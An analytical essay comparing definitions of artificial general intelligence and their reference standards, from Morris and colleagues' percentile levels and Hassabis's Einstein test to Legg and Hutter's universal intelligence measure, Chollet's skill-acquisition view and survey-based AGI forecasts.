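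The phrase "work that most people cannot do" also covers ordinary skilled work. Most adults can't nurse, wire a house or keep a company's accounts, because they never trained for it, but the average nurse or accountant is not exceptional. The argument therefore supports setting the bar at the trained professional, and needs a further reason to set it at the genius. The higher bar looks unnecessary for wealth, since employers mostly pay for competent work, and a machine that did all of it at an average level would transform the economy. It makes more sense for science, because a thousand average physicists might never have found relativity. It is hard to say whether danger justifies it. The proposer of the baby AGI grade thinks that machines with the problem-solving ability of normal smart people could do enormous harm without ever matching the best.

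### What "AGI" used to mean

The critic also claimed that current AI is not what people meant by AGI in the 15 years before language models. The early definitions don't support this very well. As Morris and colleagues report, Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine able to do "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do". In his 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*, Murray Shanahan required a system that could learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. Neither definition mentions exceptional people. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI when the term caught on, recalls in Scientific American that it was "a pejorative" aimed at researchers with narrower goals, such as teaching a computer to play games. The term then distinguished general systems from narrow ones, and had little to do with the difference between ordinary people and experts.

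The proposer of baby AGI replied that the famous warnings were about superintelligence, as the title of Bostrom's book indicates. That is fair, but the critic was talking about what readers associate with the word, which can differ from its definitions. Another participant offered a likely reason for the confusion. People had known since the chess computers of 1997 that a machine could be superhuman at one thing, but they did not expect one that could analyse differential equations better than most mathematics graduates and then get a reference wrong. They had assumed that such abilities would arrive together, so they used one word for all of them.

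### The main definitions

Most definitions now used in forecasts and company policy set the bar above the ordinary adult, but at different heights. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", the term from the earlier AI Impacts surveys. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a percentile of professionals as its standard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares AI with "top human experts". Hassabis says in The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) that he has always defined AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive abilities humans can".

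| Definition | Reference group | Tasks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AGI | "Humans" | "Most economically valuable work" | Outperform them, with a high degree of autonomy |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Adults who have the relevant skill | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | At least the 50th percentile |
| The same: Expert AGI | As above | As above | At least the 90th percentile |
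| The same: Exceptional AGI | As above | As above | At least the 99th percentile |
| The same: artificial superintelligence | All humans | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Outperform 100% of them |
| Grace and colleagues: high-level machine intelligence | "Human workers" | "Every task", ignoring any intrinsic advantage of being human | "Better and more cheaply", without human help |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | Professionals in each mainly non-physical occupation, as they performed in 2025 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation | Outperform the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
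| AI Futures Project: AGI | "Top human experts" | "Virtually all cognitive tasks" | At least as good |
| Hassabis: AGI | Humans collectively, with Einstein as the test case | All cognitive abilities | Find general relativity from what people knew in 1911 |

Some of these are less exact than they look. OpenAI's charter doesn't mention experts, although the people who do economically valuable work have mostly trained for it. Morris and colleagues think the charter's definition best matches their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile, but a reader could equally take "humans" to mean average workers. "Most" work could also mean most tasks, most hours or most wages. A reader of the AI Futures Project's forecasts objected that "virtually all" needs its own definition. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes its AGI question as about "top human performance", but the question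 itself uses the 90th percentile. For accountants, that would mean the top tenth of the profession rather than the single best accountant.

The percentiles of Morris and colleagues count only adults who already have the skill. Suppose one adult in a hundred can program, and all of them program better than everyone else. A system at the 50th percentile of programmers then outperforms 99.5% of all adults, and one at the 90th percentile outperforms 99.9%. Nearly every adult can read a newspaper, so the 50th percentile of those who can is close to the typical adult. "Competent AGI" is therefore an ordinary-person standard for common skills and an expert standard for rare ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for "median human-level" ability and treats Competent AGI as the same thing, which is roughly right only for common skills.

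Morris and colleagues do not always follow their own rule. They rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert partly because its pictures are better than most people could draw, although the rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw. They also leave open which tasks to test and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high and probably short of 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the way percentiles are converted into levels needs to be specified further, and that no fixed procedure governs later changes to the standard. Google DeepMind could therefore revise a standard that others use to judge its products.

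### The Einstein test

Hassabis sets the highest bar in the table apart from superintelligence. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, adds "And I mean all", and hopes for a new Einstein, Picasso or Mozart. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he asked whether a system that plays Go like a world champion could have invented the game. 程 (2026) reports in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that he also dismisses the race for higher scores on fixed tests as optimisation for narrow tasks.

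To run the Einstein test, researchers would train a system only on what people knew before a chosen date and see whether it found what Einstein found next. The date matters considerably. In Hassabis's February version, the training data stops at 1911 and the system has to find general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein had by then published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so the system would start from his first steps. 程 describes a version in which the data stops at 1901 and the system has to produce the work in Einstein's 1905 papers, on special relativity, the photoelectric effect and the motion of particles in a liquid. That system would not have Einstein's earlier steps, but it would have to make several discoveries instead of one.

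In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models could not pass this test. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule in many observations, and abduction proposes a new explanation. He thinks models have mastered induction and are getting good at deduction. He thinks a model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's starting assumptions but could not arrive at the assumptions. There were too few observations in Einstein's day for anyone to have found general relativity by induction. He suggests that models trained to simulate the physical world might be able to arrive at such assumptions.

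This argument seems right about why general relativity is a hard case. It is weaker as a claim about what language models can never do, because Zahavy argues from a single discovery and has not run the test. The test would be difficult to run because any page written after the cutoff could reveal the answer, and there is much less text from before 1911 than today's models train on. The testers would also have to tell the system which problem to work on without hinting at which facts turned out to matter.

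Passing the Einstein test would be strong evidence of original thought, but failing it would mean much less. Every physicist in 1911 could read the same journals as Einstein, and almost all of them would have failed. Elon Musk made this objection, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, saying that the test defines superintelligence. Hassabis could answer that he means the abilities humans have as a species, but then the test would measure whether a system could have produced one of humanity's greatest achievements, not whether it thinks as generally as a person does. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. NewsNowGR maintains that this doesn't pass the test, which requires a new fundamental theory of physics.

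### Working out what one does not know

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defines AGI as a system that can work out things it was never taught. A long list of existing skills is not enough for him, and exams mostly test existing skills. As an example of what AI still cannot do, Byrnes imagines a system that founds a company by itself and grows it over several years to a billion dollars of annual revenue. He chose an example so far out of reach because some people look at the hardest exam questions and wonder what AI would still be unable to do once models can answer them all.

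The proposer of baby AGI agrees with Byrnes about which ability matters but objects that he sets the bar at genius level. People differ greatly in how well they figure things out. A genius could probably solve a differential equation after an explanation of basic calculus, but an average person could not. Nearly everyone has some of the ability needed to build a billion-dollar company, but hardly anyone has enough to succeed. Byrnes replied that the company was an illustration, not part of the definition.

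His reply answers the objection but leaves the definition without a threshold. If figuring out a small new thing is enough, some models may already qualify, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles suggest. Building a company differs from solving a puzzle partly because it takes exceptional judgement, and partly because it takes years of solving one unfamiliar problem after another. Ordinary people can also solve a long series of unfamiliar problems. Someone who moves to a country where she doesn't speak the language has to find a flat, learn how the schools work and get a job, using what she learned from each step in the next. A test of this ability would keep most of what Byrnes cares about without requiring genius.

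### Comparing a machine with an organisation

No single human meets a definition that demands everything any human can do. Defenders of such a definition reply that this doesn't matter, because AI will replace organisations rather than individuals. A hospital deciding whether to let a machine make its diagnoses will compare it with the whole staff, since patients would not accept a system that diagnosed every other kind of illness only as well as a cardiologist can. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre asks readers to imagine the ten most knowledgeable and competent people they know of, including chief executives, scientists, engineers and writers. Full AGI would do what the most capable people do, without help or oversight, and he expects many copies to work together at perhaps a hundred times human speed.

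The reply gives a good reason to compare machines with groups when the question is whether they could replace groups, but it doesn't show that a single system needs every skill. No hospital employee has them all, and a hospital could use one system for scans and another for prescriptions, neither of them generally intelligent. Beating the best individual in each field is also different from beating an organisation, which can do things that none of its members could do alone, such as build an airliner. A machine might match the best person in every field and still be unable to build one if its copies coordinated badly.

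*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a way to measure performance against groups, as one of several conditions for superintelligence. It compares a machine with a group of experts on the same sets of tasks and calculates, for each set,

m = (A − H) / (s / √n)

where A and H are the average scores of the machine and the experts, n is the number of tasks, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between them from task to task. The machine counts as better on that set if m is at least about 2. The final figure is the proportion of sets on which it is better.

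A high m shows that the machine's lead is unlikely to be luck, but the lead may still be small. Suppose the machine leads by one point and s is ten points. With 100 tasks, m is 1 and the machine doesn't count as better, but with the same lead over 900 tasks, m is 3 and it does. Anyone judging whether a machine could replace a team would also need to know the size of the lead.

### How the forecast date moves with the definition

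The AI Impacts surveys offer the clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts. They ask some researchers when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got 1,714 answers to the first question and 774 to the second. They fitted a curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each person gave, then averaged the curves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave the 2016 figure for full automation as 122 years from the time of the survey.

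| Survey year | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is strangely large, because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Both questions say "human workers" and ask about feasibility, so the reference group can't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains it. Only the first question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the second, people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Some may also have thought about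 when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

Even when the definition stays the same, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. Researchers asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for its probability in fixed years put a 50% chance 34 years away. A difference of a decade or two between two surveys could therefore come from the form of the question.

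This makes comparisons with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey difficult. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The experts' conditional probability rises to 75% by 2065. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, their overall probability reaches 50% in roughly 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

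High-level machine intelligence should take longer to reach than the institute's kind of AGI, because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The institute counts only non-physical work and allows machines to cost five times as much as people. Yet the researchers' date, 2047, is earlier. They may have had average workers in mind, or the two groups may disagree about AI, but either way neither date can be used as an estimate of the other.

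Informal forecasts have the same problem, and readers have less information to correct for it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* lists "unclear definition" as a weakness of predictions by the heads of AI companies. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that the same person often uses different definitions in different forecasts. A precise question doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Three years later, OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes, which is one of those problems.

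Forecasters who define AGI more strictly don't always expect it later. In February 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. Hassabis, whose definition is stricter than the institute's, now expects AGI about two decades before the institute's experts do. He says his definition has never changed, so his forecast must have moved earlier during 2026 because his expectations of the technology changed.

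## The view that no human should set the standard

Hassabis sets all of human cognition as the standard because he thinks the human brain is general. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it isn't. In December 2025, he said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence and that humans are highly specialised.

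People disagree over whether the standard should be a bus driver or Einstein. If LeCun is right, both belong to one specialised species, and a machine could be extremely capable without resembling either. Several researchers have therefore tried to describe intelligence in a way that applies equally to a person, an octopus and a computer program.

### Whether humans are specialists

LeCun thinks we feel general because we notice only the problems we can grasp. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him saying "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, give the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They find two ideas behind the claim that humans are general. One is that an average educated adult can already plan, move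 about, reason abstractly and do much else. The other is that people can train for any task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. They think both are circular, because people take the list of tasks from what humans do and then observe that humans can do them.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. He would lose to programs that are not particularly hard to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun argues that playing chess well requires exploring a huge number of possible continuations, and people don't have enough memory for that. Evolution prepared us for the tasks our survival depended on, which did not include chess.

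The chess example shows that the best human is far from the best possible chess player. It doesn't show that humans are narrow, because generality concerns how many kinds of thing someone can do. Carlsen could also learn Italian or run a shop, which a chess program could not. Goldfeder and colleagues' echolocation example is more relevant because it concerns the range of human abilities. But some blind people learn to locate objects from the echoes of their own tongue clicks, though nowhere near as well as a bat. Goldfeder and colleagues' case is strongest for tasks that humans can't learn with any amount of training, such as finding a pattern spread across ten thousand columns of figures, which computers do routinely.

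Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he considers the brain an approximate Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He thinks a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk sided with him. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems.

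Both sides use standards that are too extreme to settle much. A home computer from the 1980s would also be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, so this property can't be what makes people impressive. The invention of chess is better evidence, because people managed it with the brains and time they had. The opposing argument counts all possible problems, but almost all of these have no pattern to find, like guessing the next number in a random list, and no mind could be good at them. If generality meant the fraction of all possible problems a system can solve, a person and a pocket calculator would both score about zero. LeCun's critics, as Fast Company reports them, compare people with calculators for this reason, and say that people can be generalists without being best at everything. Generality is then a matter of degree, and humans have a lot of it compared with anything else before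 language models.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up AGI as its goal. They think a useful goal has to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that each main definition of AGI fails at least one of these requirements. They call the "well-educated adult" standard of Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it treats a narrow set of abilities as general. OpenAI's standard of economically valuable work is hard to measure, in their view, because the list of tasks keeps growing. A standard that covers everything computable is unachievable, they argue, because a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task.

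The argument from energy assumes that every task needs its own share of energy, but someone who learns arithmetic can use it in accounting, physics and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help, but say that unrelated tasks can interfere with one another. They argue that an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins should not also be the one that folds our laundry, and give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind protein program that owes much of its success to concentrating on that one problem.

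Supporters of this view also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem of 1997. It shows that no method of learning or searching does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, with each counted equally. The theorem rules out a system that is best at everything, but it allows one that does well on all the problems anyone will ever face, because those problems have patterns in common. GPT-6 Astra does well both at expert mathematics and at puzzles it has to work out without instructions, which suggests that breadth reduces performance on individual tasks less than the proteins and laundry example implies.

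They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new tasks. They expect progress to come from models that learn from unlabelled data and plan using an internal simulation of the world.

This definition still relies partly on the human yardstick that Goldfeder and colleagues criticize. Half of it requires a machine to beat people at everything people do, which is stricter than most definitions of AGI, although the machine may take time to learn each task. Speed is also hard to reduce to a single measurement. If a system learns chess in an hour but needs a year to learn French, whoever combines the two times has to decide how much each matters. The definition also excludes useless tasks, but Goldfeder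 and colleagues leave "utility" undefined. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible meanings, both of which would depend on what people want.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the assumption, common in discussions of AI, that machines rise along a single scale until they match and then surpass humans. They describe human-level intelligence as a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard".

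Critics who call the human standard "shifting" mean that people revise it whenever a machine meets it. Chess once seemed to be a summit of human intellect, but people stopped treating it as a sign of intelligence when computers mastered it. Some of these revisions are reasonable. Before the 1990s, it made sense to think a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world champion, but Deep Blue showed that it needed mainly fast search. A doctor would likewise stop relying on a supposed symptom after finding it just as common in healthy people. The charge has more force against someone who revises the standard every time and never says in advance what result would satisfy them.

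The standard is vague because machines are already far ahead of humans at some things and far behind at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who lists every type of cognitive task, weights each one, and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Somebody else could choose an equally plausible list and weights and get a very different answer. This is a good objection to precise scores, but it doesn't rule out the clear cases that Chen and colleagues rely on.

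Chilson and Schwitzgebel's third charge is that we have no reason to favour the human pattern of abilities except that we are human. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, though they can't spell, so the two ask why apes aren't the standard. A test based on apes might include remembering which trees are in fruit, judging whether a branch will hold, and keeping track of who outranks whom. GPT-5 and most professors would have done badly on much of it. People also have weaknesses that we tend to leave out when we describe general intelligence. We read slowly, hold few things in mind at once, find abstract logic difficult and soon lose skills we don't practise. Nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

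The practical answer to the question about apes is that nobody is deciding whether to give an ape's job to a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this and still object, because it gives no reason to think that intelligence consists of the human pattern.

They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they count it as more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Because there are very many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to count or weigh them, they think intelligence varies along a vast number of dimensions and can't be reduced to one. They call intelligence "familiar" if it resembles ours and "strange" if it combines strengths and weaknesses in a pattern we don't recognise. They expect AI to remain strange, without passing through a stage of being roughly like a person before it becomes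 superhuman. GPT-5, which got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, fits this prediction well.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that say what a picture shows. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it a wildly wrong label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that classifiers don't understand what they label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors with optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

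On this view, a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and a high IQ test score doesn't show that it has the abilities that usually accompany such a score in a person. Both points seem right, but strange errors can still be a good reason not to use a system. Drivers expect other drivers to make human mistakes, such as misjudging a gap, and allow for them. It is much harder to allow for a self-driving car that suddenly mistakes a stop sign for something else, even if it has fewer accidents on average.

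### Anthropocentric bias in testing

People who test animals have long known that a test can favour the species that designed it. Legg and Hutter (2007) mention in *Universal Intelligence* that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. An experimenter who used only coloured lights might conclude that rats can't learn these relationships.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two similar mistakes in "Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation". They use "auxiliary oversight" to mean overlooking something that prevents a model from showing an ability it has, such as confusing instructions or a required answer format that it handles badly. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is their term for denying that a model has an ability because it doesn't do the task the way people do. Anthropofabulation, Buckner's term for judging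 others against an idealised human, is a related error.

A study of grammar illustrates auxiliary oversight. Earlier researchers had found that people were better than language models at sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where a careless reader might expect "is". But only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind gave large models a short prompt with some examples, the models did better than the people had.

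Defenders of a model could blame any failure on an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, so they need evidence that the obstacle caused it. Researchers usually look for this evidence by removing the obstacle and testing again, as Lampinen did. Similarly, models solved the pattern puzzles much better from written descriptions than from pictures. If a model still fails after several fair attempts to help it, it most likely lacks the ability.

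Mechanistic chauvinism is harder to test for, because people disagree about whether the mechanism matters. Feser, who thinks computers never respond to meaning, believes it matters more than anything else. Millière and Rathkopf recommend studying a model's internal workings as well as its behavior, so that researchers can tell an unfamiliar method that works generally from a trick that works only on the test. A child who multiplies by an odd method, for example, can still multiply if the method works on new numbers. This distinction seems right for anyone who wants to know what a model will do next.

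### Legg and Hutter's definition

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure of intelligence, unlike IQ, that could apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. They looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common, and defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this definition mathematically.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a better agent will notice and change its guess. Almost any game, exam or job could have this form, and nobody has to explain the goal in words, since the agent can learn it from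 the rewards.

An agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, seen as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
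| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's "universal intelligence" |

An infinite number of environments can't all have equal weight in an average, so some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit description about one in a billion. Their example of Occam's razor is the series 2, 4, 6, 8, which nearly everyone continues with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58, which would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. Agents that expect simple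 patterns do better, on average, when simple environments have more weight.

The measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. Deep Blue also scores low, because it plays one complicated game superbly and can do nothing else. A crude learner that records in a table what it saw, what it did and what reward followed scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can pick up easy patterns in many environments. AIXI has the highest possible score. It is an imaginary agent that considers every possible environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

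Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score on their measure. They point out that much of the human brain is devoted to processing information from the senses, and suggest that some learning programs might not be far behind us. Anyone who treats people as the agreed example of general intelligence would take a low human score as a sign that the measure is wrong, but LeCun could take it as confirmation of his view that human intelligence isn't general.

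Goldfeder and colleagues complain that the definition rewards ability more than adaptability. This seems unfair, because the agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and its rewards count from the first turn, so a slow learner loses part of its score. Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

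To know K(μ), we would have to be sure we had found the shortest program that describes the environment. We could run all the shorter candidates and check their output, but some would never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. A program that has run for a year might produce the right description tomorrow, so we can find shorter and shorter programs without knowing whether we have found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore estimate the score by testing agents on a random sample of programs. Legg and Hutter regard this as normal, because nobody can prove that a sequence of numbers is perfectly random either, yet statisticians have a precise definition of randomness and imperfect tests for it.

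A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on its language. Legg and Hutter's definition fixes the language by assuming a particular "reference machine", an idealised computer. The choice of machine can greatly change an environment's weight, because K is an exponent in the formula and 20 extra bits can divide the weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter say that the choice hardly matters for K, because a program for one machine will run on another if we add a translator of fixed length. A 20-bit translator adds very little to a description a million bits long, but it may be longer than the shortest descriptions, and the environments with those descriptions have most of the weight.

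Suppose we design a machine on which the single digit 1 means "chess", and every other environment has its old description with a 0 in front. Chess now has a weight of one half. Deep Blue gets close to half of the maximum score from chess alone, while the crude learner gets almost nothing from chess and less than half of the maximum from all other environments combined. Deep Blue would almost certainly overtake the crude learner, although neither system has changed.

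Such a machine is contrived, and Legg and Hutter restrict their claim to "reasonable" ones, but the mathematics doesn't define which machines are reasonable. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded that an agent's score under the definition is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of machine. They also showed that an unlucky or hostile choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. This criticism comes in part from Hutter, who co-invented the measure. Later work often treats the choice as an explicit part of the measure. For example, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a symmetrical version in which an agent that acts at random scores exactly a half, and the lowest score goes to a variant of AIXI that tries to minimize its reward.

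Others object to the preference for simplicity. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments that can be described in 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. Most of what separates an expert from a beginner probably takes much longer to describe, so it would barely affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting those environments.

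Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid the bias of ordinary intelligence tests, whose designers decide how much to emphasise words, logic or pictures, partly according to their culture and values. Their measure replaces many of these decisions with a single choice of reference machine. That is an improvement because the choice is explicit, but the ranking of any two agents still depends on it.

### Chollet's definition

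François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, agrees that skill at a fixed task is a poor sign of intelligence. His 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" argues that a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated range of tasks. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it becomes skilled after less experience, with less built-in knowledge, at tasks that differ more from those it has seen before.

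If two programs reach the same level of skill at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after five million, an ordinary test would give them equal scores. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, provided its developer hadn't built in the winning strategy. Checking this requires knowing what each program started with, which is difficult for a language model because a puzzle that is new to us may resemble thousands of pages in the model's training data. It is also difficult for people, because evolution gives children a good deal of knowledge about objects and other people before anyone teaches them.

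Chollet accepts that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, but he thinks researchers should still compare AI with humans and use tasks that humans can do. He argues that a measure of intelligence needs a definite range of tasks, and that the tasks that matter to humans are the only range we currently know how to describe and assess. If a system were brilliant at problems that meant nothing to us, we might be unable to tell that it was solving them. He designed the ARC puzzles to require only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and can be counted, so that people and machines would start from roughly the same place.

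Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject his advice to compare progress with humans. They think this advice may mislead researchers, since systems that improve through self-play or large-scale search can surpass humans without imitating them. This is a good reason not to copy human methods, but it doesn't answer Chollet's point about assessment, because the self-taught systems they have in mind mostly play games with rules that humans wrote, where it is easy to see who won.

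### Choosing the weights

All of these proposals have to combine results from different tasks, and how the results are combined can determine which system ranks highest. As an example with invented scores, suppose we test three machines on conversation and on handling objects.

| | Conversation | Handling objects | Total if conversation counts for 70% | Total if conversation counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
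| Chatbot | 90 | 20 | 69 | 41 |
| Warehouse robot | 20 | 90 | 41 | 69 |
| Household robot | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Whether the chatbot or the warehouse robot ranks higher depends on the weights, and with equal weights they tie at 55. We could not find out which is more intelligent overall by testing them further, because we already know everything about their performance. The household robot beats both whatever the weights, because it is better at each task.

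The objection to a single scale doesn't rule out every ranking, because we can rank two systems without weighting their abilities if one is at least as good at everything and better at something. Superintelligence, in the common definition that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote from Bostrom, greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains, so the idea doesn't depend on a precise scale. They doubt that such a system is coming soon, because they think we will probably keep some advantages over machines as long as machines differ from us in their basic design. But that is a prediction about technology, and it could be wrong even if they are right about scales.

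When systems have mixed strengths, someone has to decide how much each ability counts. Defenders of the human standard reply that humans should decide, because human purposes are at stake. A hospital buying a diagnostic system has good reason to care about X-rays and none to care about echolocation. The critics rely on something similar. Goldfeder and colleagues need a notion of usefulness, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments "of interest", which presumably means of interest to someone.

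The reply works, but it justifies a different set of weights for each purpose. An employer might care most about reliability over a working week. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control would give hacking and persuasion a lot of weight, and decorating a bathroom hardly any. The two could disagree about whether the same system was above human level, and both be right for their own purposes.

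Human purposes can also determine which tasks count, even if human performance doesn't determine what score is good enough. Builders choose a crane by the load it has to lift, not by how much a person can carry. Biologists check AlphaFold's predictions against protein structures measured in the laboratory, and knowing that the program beats a person's guesses would tell them little. People need a human comparison when a person and a machine are alternatives for the same job. A patient choosing between a surgeon and a surgical robot wants to know which has the lower death rate, so the surgeon's record is the standard.

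## The view that humans differ little from one another and greatly from other animals

Some writers on AI risk think humans are nearly equal in intelligence when compared with other animals and with the machines people might one day build. In their view, human intelligence covers a small part of a very long scale, and that part looks wide to us only because we are within it. If they are right, it matters much less whether a machine has to match a bus driver or Einstein to count as human-level.

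### From the mouse to Einstein

*My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein because, Yudkowsky says, we deal only with other humans in ordinary life. His own scale starts with the mouse, followed by the chimpanzee, and then the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. All four are near the left end, and the scale continues to the right, with room for minds far more capable than any person's.

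Yudkowsky groups Einstein with the village idiot because they share a brain design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had a few minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky compares to "engine tweaks", but he thinks the "brain-design-distance" between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is vastly greater. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart.

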